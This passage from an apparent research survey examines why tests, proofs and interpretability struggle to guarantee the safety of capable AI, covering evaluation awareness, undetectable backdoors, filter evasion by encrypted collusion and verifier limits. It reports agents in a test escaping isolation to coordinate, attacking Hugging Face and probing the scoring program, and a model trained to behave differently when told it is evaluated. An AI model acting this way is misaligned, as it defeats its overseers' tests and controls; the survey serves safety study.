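A factor of ten is good accuracy for an event nobody has yet seen, and such a warning could be very useful before a release. It is weaker support for a guarantee. The largest test set in these comparisons had 1,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets. They think the method would extend further, but going from 1,000 queries to a hundred billion tasks means extrapolating over eight orders of magnitude.

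The forecast then depends on the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the rarest and worst cases, keeping the same shape all the way out, which it might not. If a model has a hidden flaw that only one exact phrase sets off, every query without the phrase would have an elicitation probability of practically zero. There would be no near misses to extrapolate from, and the forecast would be falsely reassuring. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, so they did not study distribution shift, though they note that attackers adapt and that people put new models to new uses.

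### A test comes before the opportunity

Distribution shift is a problem for any product. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. The problem grows with a system's capability, because a more capable system can do things in use that were never possible in the test.

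A bound on the failure rate can be correct and still not rule out a serious danger. Suppose that one task in a million gives a system a real chance to shut out the people in charge, and that it would take every such chance. If testers draw 300,000 tasks at random from ordinary use, about 74% of the time none will contain such a chance. The testers will then correctly report a failure rate below one in 100,000, but a billion tasks would give the system about a thousand chances.

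If testers know which situations would give the system a chance to take control, they can test only those. This is good practice and can greatly reduce the number of trials, but foreseeing the situations is hard if the system is better than the testers at finding security holes or persuading officials. Tests on weaker models do not solve this problem, since a weaker model may have passed up an opportunity only because it did not notice it. Testers also have to stage the opportunities, because real ones are too dangerous to offer, and the system must not realise that they are staged.

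### When the system recognises the test

Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Recognizing a test can also change the results. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, so their scores may have overstated how safe they were. Such texts are on the public web, which developers already use to train models.

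Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out formally what a test can establish about a system that might recognise it. The paper describes a system by its policy, meaning the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far and any cue about whether this is a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe the system in only a finite set of situations.
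2. The system's policy can depend on the cue.
3. Two different dispositions exist that produce the same behaviour in every situation the testers observe and different behaviour in some others.

No test confined to those situations can tell the two dispositions apart. The probability of any transcript depends on what the testers do and how the system replies. Both dispositions give the same replies with the same probabilities there, so every possible set of results is equally likely under either, and repeating the tests would not help.

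Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated robots crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One robot always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful robot failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful robot failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, so few failures in 100,000 runs would support a very strict bound on the failure rate, and that bound would be true for test conditions.

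The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that two such dispositions exist. It does not show how likely training is to produce the bad one. A critic could reply that training tends to find simple solutions, and that "behave well" is simpler than "behave well when someone is watching". Santos-Grueiro answers with an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. After further training on about 1,500 examples, the model gave one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a different label when told that it was in real use, with no errors on new questions.

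This shows that a model can easily learn to switch, but Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained it to switch, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. The switch was also fragile: when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label only 16% of the time. When the reworded announcements indicated real use, it gave the real-use label once in 1,440 attempts. A more capable model would probably respond to a cue's meaning rather than its exact wording, which would make the switch more reliable and harder to expose by accident.

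Santos-Grueiro also derives a more hopeful result. A system that cannot tell tests from use cannot treat them differently. Let I be the amount of information that the system receives about which of the two it is in, on a scale where a perfect cue scores about 0.69. Let V be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action. Then

V ≤ √(2 × I)

To be sure that the difference is at most 1%, testers would have to keep I below 0.00005. For a difference of at most one in a hundred billion, the limit is 5 × 10⁻²³, which no realistic test could achieve. These are conditions for certainty, and a system may well behave the same in both settings even if it can tell them apart. Still, the formula gives developers a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible, for example by building them from records of what users have asked. *When Evaluation Becomes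 a Side Channel* (2026) uses the same idea of leaking information but does not claim that anyone can measure the leak directly or remove it in practice.

Santos-Grueiro recommends looking inside the system as well as at its behaviour, because two dispositions that produce the same actions may do so through different internal computations. The theorem does not cover evidence about those computations, and it does not change the fact that a failed test is good evidence that something is wrong.

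### Running out of hard tasks

Developers also use tests to argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain kind of harm. That argument depends on the model failing some of the tasks. If it passes them all, the testers know that it can do the hardest task, but not how much more it can do.

METR had this problem when measuring how long a task AI systems can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then has a model attempt them. It fits a curve to the results, relating task length to the model's chance of success. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. The method works well if the model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it passes most of the long ones too, the curve reaches 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on a few results and on the shape of curve METR chose.

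In May 2026 METR warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Timing one person on each of thirty month-long tasks would require paying for two and a half years of skilled work before the first model made an attempt. METR also could not measure a human time for tasks that no person can do.

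Hard, realistic tests of capable agents can cause damage, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI learned something important about its agents from this, but only after they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

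## What logic and complexity theory say cannot be checked

Tests don't show what a system would do in situations that nobody tried. A proof could cover those situations too, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can settle certain questions about programs, including whether a program is safe. These theorems are too narrow to establish that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system, though some writers draw that conclusion. Several apply to a ten-line program as much as to a superintelligence, and only a few have anything to do with the system being more capable than its checker.

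### Why no checker can handle every program

Suppose someone claims to have a universal safety checker. It reads the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Now pick any other program and call it Q. It might be searching for the solution to a puzzle, and perhaps nobody knows whether it will ever find one and stop. A few lines of code turn Q into a new program:

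1. Run Q in isolation, so that nothing it does can reach the safe.
2. If Q stops, open the safe.

The new program is safe exactly when Q runs for ever, so we can use the checker's result to work out whether Q stops. Because Q could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it eventually stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's output is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H's output is that it doesn't. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist, and neither can a safety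 checker that could be used to build H.

The unsolvable cases can look ordinary. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture (1742), no such number exists. The program is easy to understand, but nobody knows whether it is safe. It would pass any test that people could feasibly run, because the conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

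In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can determine for every program whether it has such a property. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that does nothing has the property, and that some program B lacks it. A program that silently runs Q and then behaves like B will have the property if Q never stops, and lack it if Q does. (If doing nothing lacks the property, choose a B that has it.)

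The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily confirm that a program contains no instruction to open the safe, and if that instruction is the only way to open it, the program cannot open the safe.

### From the halting problem to superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the halting argument to AI. It defines containing a system as blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Deciding whether such a system will do harm is then at least as hard as the halting problem, so no procedure can contain it in every case. The journal version, published in January 2021, got a lot of press attention.

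The theorem is correct, but its assumption that a system can run every program does not by itself rule out containment. A computer with no connection to the safe can run every program and still never open it. The impossibility arises when a system can also take the forbidden action and somebody wants to allow exactly the harmless uses of it. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss isolation but object that it could mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence. They also acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but reply that no such restriction would suit a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but it is an engineering judgement that does not follow from computability theory.

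The theorem also concerns a single procedure that has to judge every program, while a developer wants to judge only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made the related point that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now favours this reply. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can, and no procedure can identify them all. In 2016 the record for five states was still unsettled, because about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved this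 part by studying particular machines.

### Evidence of a violation and evidence of safety

A checker that cannot always reach a verdict might still find evidence for the verdicts it does reach. Pérez-Acle allows the checker unlimited time but requires a certificate for each verdict. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check without repeating the search that found it. If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps after which it does so, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the result. Every violation of "never open the safe" therefore has a certificate, and a checker with unlimited time will find it.

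Many safe programs have certificates, but no sound set of rules, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, covers all of them. If one did, someone could find out whether any program Q stops by running Q while searching for a certificate that "run Q, then open the safe" is safe. Either Q would stop or the search would find a certificate, and this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

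Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a program that is safe but that the rules never certify. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe and the rules would be wrong. Since the rules are sound, they never certify it, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the code that checks the certificates.

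For some requirements, even a violation may be impossible to confirm. Confidentiality, for example, requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. If a run with one secret has published a line and a run with the other has published nothing, the program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may simply be slow. The same problem arises when a program must eventually answer every request. If it has not answered a request yet, it may still do so, and even after answering a thousand requests, it may ignore the next one.

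In general, evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record can show that the requirement has been met and nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle advises people who write specifications to use requirements of this kind, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. This is useful but usually means accepting a weaker guarantee, since a system can publish a perfect attestation and then do something terrible.

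### What a time limit changes

If operators stop a program after an hour, its safety is no longer undecidable, because a checker can run it for the full hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and see what happens. Reading the code and reaching a verdict in a few seconds would be much more convenient, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right that quickly.

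The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes with time to spare, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take essentially the whole hour on this one.

A similar argument applies to memory. If a program can contain and run the checker, it can do the opposite of what the checker predicts. So a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than roughly m bits. This limit does depend on the relative size of the checker and the system, but not on their relative intelligence, and a laboratory can give its checker more memory than the model has. Time is the harder problem, because a program with m bits of memory has up to 2^m possible states, and an always-correct checker may need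 about that many steps. At a billion steps a second, checking a program with only 100 bits of memory could take about 40 trillion years.

Ordinary programs rarely come near these worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the entire collection, and a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle also tried seven shortcuts on programs written to contradict them, and all seven failed every time.

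We can infer little about AI models from random programs a few lines long, but the contrast is relevant. The theorem holds whether or not a system is intelligent, but intelligence affects how likely people are to encounter the bad case, because a capable system that knew how its checker worked could look for behaviour that the checker would misjudge.

### Designing programs to be checkable

A checker may reject some safe programs, as long as it admits every program it is required to admit and no forbidden ones. It therefore doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that such a checker is possible exactly when some set that a machine can check contains all the required programs and only permitted ones. The Linux operating system already takes this approach with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. Its verifier admits only the extensions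 it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar for AI. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but point out that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned. In their view, developers should build safety into a system's architecture rather than try to add it to an existing model afterwards. They also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

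The list also excludes some safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest possible list on very small machines, admitting a machine only if it contained no forbidden operation. The list admitted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five. Better lists would exclude fewer safe machines, but nobody knows whether any checkable class could include a generally superhuman system, and developers don't currently build models by assembling proven operations.

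### Why finite networks can be too hard to check

A trained network carries out a fixed number of arithmetic operations to produce one fragment of text and then stops, and it accepts only finitely many inputs. A checker could therefore, in principle, try them all. The halting problem concerns arbitrary programs and doesn't rule this out, but trying every input would take too long.

Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off. Once a checker fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and finding a bad input is easy. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

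*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a verifier that avoids trying most of these patterns. As Großmann notes, it also showed that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is a bad input, which someone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

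*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) considers the opposite question of whether a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input, is safe on every input. For any logical formula, such as "A or not B", one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is true on every input. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a well-known hard problem, so checking the policy is hard too, and the preprint classifies it as coNP-complete. A single unsafe input is enough to show quickly that a policy is not perfectly safe, but no known kind of short certificate can always confirm that a policy is. This resembles Pérez-Acle's asymmetry, except that the obstacle here is lack of time rather than impossibility.

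Yao also considers policies with a small, acceptable error rate, but the result covers only rates below the smallest nonzero rate possible. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, that smallest rate is about one in 10³⁰. A standard of one catastrophe in a hundred billion tasks is far looser, so the theorem does not rule it out. Yao then argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible, but this does not follow from the classification.

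Transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, can be harder still to check. At each position in a text, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to collect information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified version in which each attention step picks out exactly one position, whereas a real model blends information from many. They considered a very simple safety question, which is whether a transformer that answers yes or no to each text ever answers yes. They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the question. Researchers have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no efficient method, whereas they only believe this about NP-complete problems.

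Transformers are hard to check partly because a small one can do so much. A transformer whose size grows only modestly with a number N can count to 2^(2^N) and accept only texts at least that long. For N = 10, the shortest such text would have more than 10³⁰⁸ characters. Bergsträßer and colleagues also compared transformers with finite automata, simple machines for which the same question is easy. An automaton that does the same job as one of these transformers can be doubly exponentially larger.

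A real model accepts texts only up to a fixed length, so a trigger that long could never reach it. This limit makes finding a bad text far easier, though still hard. The problem is then in NP, because anyone who has the text can check it by running the model on it.

Bergsträßer and colleagues found the same extreme difficulty in deciding whether two transformers give the same answer to every text. A developer might well need to check this after modifying an approved model. For one restricted class of transformers, they proved a tighter upper limit on how hard it can be to decide whether at least one text gets a yes. They suggest looking for classes that cannot encode such large counters, which should be easier to verify. Großmann cites these results to argue against general guarantees, but acknowledges that they describe worst cases and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

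### Filters with less computing power than the model

The results so far would hold even if the checker were much more capable than the system. Limits that depend on how much computing the checker can do compared with the system are more relevant to the capability gap.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied the filters that companies place around a model to block dangerous requests or answers. A prompt filter screens each request before it reaches the model. It has to accept nearly all innocent requests to be useful, and it usually does much less computing than the model to be affordable. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain requests that lead to harmful output from innocent ones.

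The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have candidates but no proof that they are secure. The result also requires innocent requests to be varied, so it would not apply to an operator who accepted only a short list of fixed requests.

This makes the worry about weak overseers precise, because the model can extract meaning from the request that the filter doesn't have enough time to extract. Ball and colleagues see two problems with fixing this by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. Someone would then have to establish that the filter is aligned, and anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the model.

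However, extra computing power does not always help. Ball and colleagues prove two further results for a model that cooperates with a malicious user. If the two share a secret key, no filter with a realistic running time can detect their messages, even if it runs for much longer than the model. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. If the user has only the model's public key, the same holds, assuming public-key encryption is secure. In both cases the filter fails because it lacks the key, so a more intelligent filter would also fail unless it could break the encryption.

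Ball and colleagues show a different difficulty with filtering the model's answers. For any model, there could be another, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof again assumes time-lock puzzles, and it uses a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They compare such an answer to a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the damage appears only when someone carries out the plan. They chose the standard of harm to make the proof work, and many real harms are easier to recognise. But the difficulty may grow as systems become more capable, since people will ask them for plans whose consequences nobody can work out in advance.

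Ball and colleagues admit that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They also mention a flaw in Ethereum programs that people had considered theoretical until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters that see only a model's inputs and outputs, and that checkers need access to its internals.

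### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Access to the internals may not be enough to check a model if someone has tampered with it. A backdoor is a hidden change that leaves a model behaving normally except on inputs altered in a way that only the person who planted it knows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

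"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first is that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find in a realistic time by trying inputs and looking at the answers. In the second, the backdoor is undetectable even to an inspector who can see everything, including the model's adjustable numbers and its training data. This stronger result assumes that certain mathematical problems about noisy data are hard, and it applies only to particular training methods based on random features, in which training leaves a randomly chosen part of the model fixed.

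Both results assume that someone plants the backdoor and holds the key. They do not show that ordinary training would produce one by accident. They also do not depend on the system being superhuman, since a mediocre programmer could plant a backdoor that a far more capable inspector would miss. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues described ways to remove some backdoors without first detecting them.

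The results matter more if AI systems take over the training of other AI systems. A misaligned system could then be the dishonest developer, and its overseers might be unable to find what it had hidden in the new model, even with full access to it.

### Vouching for a smarter successor

OpenAI's Superalignment plan would have used one AI system to help align the next, stronger one, so each system would have had to judge a more capable successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then researchers at MIRI, pointed out in 2015 that a system cannot judge a smarter successor by predicting its actions in detail, because a system that could do that would already be as smart as the successor. It would need some general reason for trust, such as knowing that the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe.

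In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that even this reason is surprisingly hard to use. Let T be the axioms and rules of proof that the first system uses, and suppose its successor also uses T. The successor will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that all those actions will be safe, the first system must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", for proofs it has not yet seen. That inference looks harmless for a system that already relies on T.

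Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules it out. The theorem applies to any system of proof that includes basic arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A method that Kurt Gödel invented supplies a sentence S that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and together these give P. So if T proves S, T proves P, and T can prove this fact about itself.
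3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S.
4. So T proves S, and by step 2 it proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. If T could prove this for every S, it could prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "this catastrophic action is safe".

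The first system can get around this by reasoning with a stronger theory, T plus an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy. It can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve one that uses a theory weaker than T, so each generation must use a weaker theory than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They described ways for a chain of successors to continue without end, but each had drawbacks.

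Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that trusting successors too easily is also dangerous. A system that does so may put off an important task forever, because each version proves that a later one will do it. They offered partial solutions to both problems.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner learns to trust its own future probabilities, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust rests on high probability rather than proof. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the procedure is much too slow to use. The result about trust also concerns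 a later stage of the same reasoner, which is easier to trust than a successor with a different design.

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. It also argues that adding a second AI to supervise the first, and a third to supervise the second, leaves the same problem with the last supervisor. The first claim applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under modification, so, like the theorem, it rules out only a method that works for every system and every way of modifying it. A developer could still allow only those modifications that pass a particular check.

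The Löbian obstacle is limited in a similar way, because it arises when a reasoner must trust proofs before seeing them. If the successor has to present each proof before it acts, an outside program can check the steps and accept the conclusion without relying on any general statement about T. People still have to believe that T's axioms are true, but mathematicians already believe this of the axioms of arithmetic from long experience, without a proof from within arithmetic. This works even when the successor is much smarter than the program checking it, as long as the successor can express its reasons as proofs and cannot act without presenting them.

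## Inspecting the network's internals

A model's developers can read all its weights, the adjustable numbers it computes with, and they know exactly what arithmetic it does with them. In principle, they could work out how the model would respond to an input without giving it that input. Claims based on the weights could therefore cover untested inputs, including situations too dangerous to stage. This approach would also avoid the problem of models recognising tests, because the model would not be running.

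A network's weights are easy to read, but it is hard to draw conclusions from them that hold for every possible input. Researchers have so far done this only for networks much smaller than a modern language model, or when the conclusions were very modest.

### Following a whole range of inputs

Bound propagation checks a whole range of inputs at once. A program called a verifier goes through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that the results at each layer cannot exceed. If the limits on the final output exclude everything the specification forbids, no input in the range can violate the specification.

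Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It calculates

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), where a = x₁ − x₂

As before, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and changes nothing else. The simplest kind of verifier works with intervals:

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a lies between −1 and 1, and so does −a.
2. ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) therefore each lie between 0 and 1.
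3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

The true maximum is 1. Whenever a is positive, −a is negative, so at least one of the two terms is always zero, and y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The interval method treats the terms separately, so it allows both to be 1 at once, which no input can produce. If the specification requires y to stay below 1.5, the network satisfies it, but this verifier cannot confirm that.

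The gap between the interval bound and the true maximum grows with depth. Suppose we build a deeper network from copies of this one, where each copy's inputs are the outputs of two copies in the layer before. The true maximum is still 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. But the interval bound doubles at every layer, so after ten layers it is 1,024.

Better verifiers keep track of how the intermediate results depend on one another. When a lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is never more than (a + 1)/2, and ReLU(−a) is never more than (1 − a)/2. Adding these limits cancels a and shows that ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) is never more than 1. In most networks, straight-line limits like these are also too loose, so a verifier may have to tighten them by splitting the problem into cases, such as a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0. Each further split can double the number of cases, and this growth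 is the practical effect of network verification being NP-complete. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually "sound but incomplete", as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts it. When they report that a property holds, it does, but they leave some properties undecided.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition shows how far this has got. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 verifiers, which had to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it before time ran out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are some of its results:

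| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state the controlled machine can be in | 6 proved, 6 violated, of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice to turn follows set rules across ranges of positions and speeds | 139 proved, 47 violated, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if every pixel changes very slightly | 123 proved, of 200 |
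| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label if chosen pixels change slightly | 18 proved, of 18 |

VGG16 is large by the standards of this field, but its design dates from 2014. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 1,270 times as many as VGG16. GPT-3 was also a transformer. The two vision transformers in the table had only two or three layers, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and GPT-3 had over two million times as many weights as the larger one. Some other networks in the competition also contained transformers, but they had only four or five inputs.

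The properties proved are even further from what people want to know about a powerful system. The proofs about VGG16 cover infinitely many untested images, but each is a slightly altered version of one of 18 known images. Other proofs cover a machine's whole range of states, but only for controllers with two to six inputs, where somebody could write down exactly what counts as safe, and nobody has written a comparable definition for a model that gives legal advice.

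Whether a proof is possible depends on more than the network's size. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers with about a million weights each, the verifier α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 cases, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

One set of problems did involve language. A language model converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights classified the lists, for example to detect when a user was asking whether they were talking to a machine. For each sentence, the verifiers had to show that the small network gave the right answer for every list in a box that contained the lists for various paraphrases. They proved this in 418 cases and found violations in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model, so they guarantee nothing about a paraphrase that it places outside the box.

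*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It tests whether findings about the model's attention on one input still hold when the numbers representing that input change very slightly. In the second of the model's twelve layers, a standard method that uses straight-line limits certified 0.2% of 480 such findings, while a new method certified 47.9%. This is a big improvement, but the findings describe one step in an early layer, and the model's answers come from the last layer.

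Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave a wrong answer at least once or reported a violation without a valid example, and even the winner did so once. A tool named ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than the 123 of the next-best tool. That may be a real advance, but the people who set those problems had removed nearly every case with a known violation, so a false report of a proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the second-place tool, directed by two researchers over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to supply a proof that another program can check.

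### Explanations that shorten proofs

A verifier treats a network as a set of arithmetic operations, without using whatever method the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover that method by studying the weights and intermediate results. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of the method could make a proof shorter.

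Researchers trained 151 very small, one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they tried them all and found that the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Testing every input counts as a proof, but it took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model and would quickly become impossible with longer inputs.

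The researchers then worked out how the models did it. Each model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to into its answer. Given 12, 60, 31 and 45, it attends to the 60 about a hundred million times as much as to the 45, so its answer is 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation let them prove something about all 16.8 million inputs while checking far fewer. They assumed the worst about the order of the numbers and looked only at inputs with at most three different numbers. The resulting proof took about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than checking every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and took about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only around 70%. Those that bounded the leftover terms more crudely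 guaranteed 35% or less.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and for a given length, a more faithful explanation led to a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests using such proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof built on it will be long or its bound will be weak, however convincing the explanation sounds.

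A proof must allow for the most damaging possible values in every part of the network it does not explain. For example, if an explanation leaves out 100 small terms that each add or subtract 0.01, and the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel and their total is usually around 0.1. But unless the proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it must allow for a total of 1. In a larger network, these allowances build up from one part to the next until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to using the method on bigger models. Even on a task that a child can do, their 95.3% guarantee leaves room for failure on about one input in 20.

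### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tries to avoid this obstacle by using heuristic arguments instead of proofs. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated, and the estimate is revised when somebody points out a connection. In the tiny network from earlier, with both inputs chosen at random, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) are each 1/6 on average. If they were unrelated, their product would average 1/36. Once somebody notices that at least one of them is zero for any input, the estimate drops to 0, which is correct.

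A heuristic estimate can be useful without explaining every part of a network. But new information can overturn such an estimate, though not a correct proof. A guarantee based on a heuristic estimate therefore assumes that nobody has missed an important connection, and a dangerous hidden flaw might well be such a connection.

ARC wants to use these arguments to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in tests. A tester with a million samples, for example, could not distinguish a probability of one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton take a model M, a known distribution of inputs x, and a program C that returns 1 if an output is of the unwanted kind, and try to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1.

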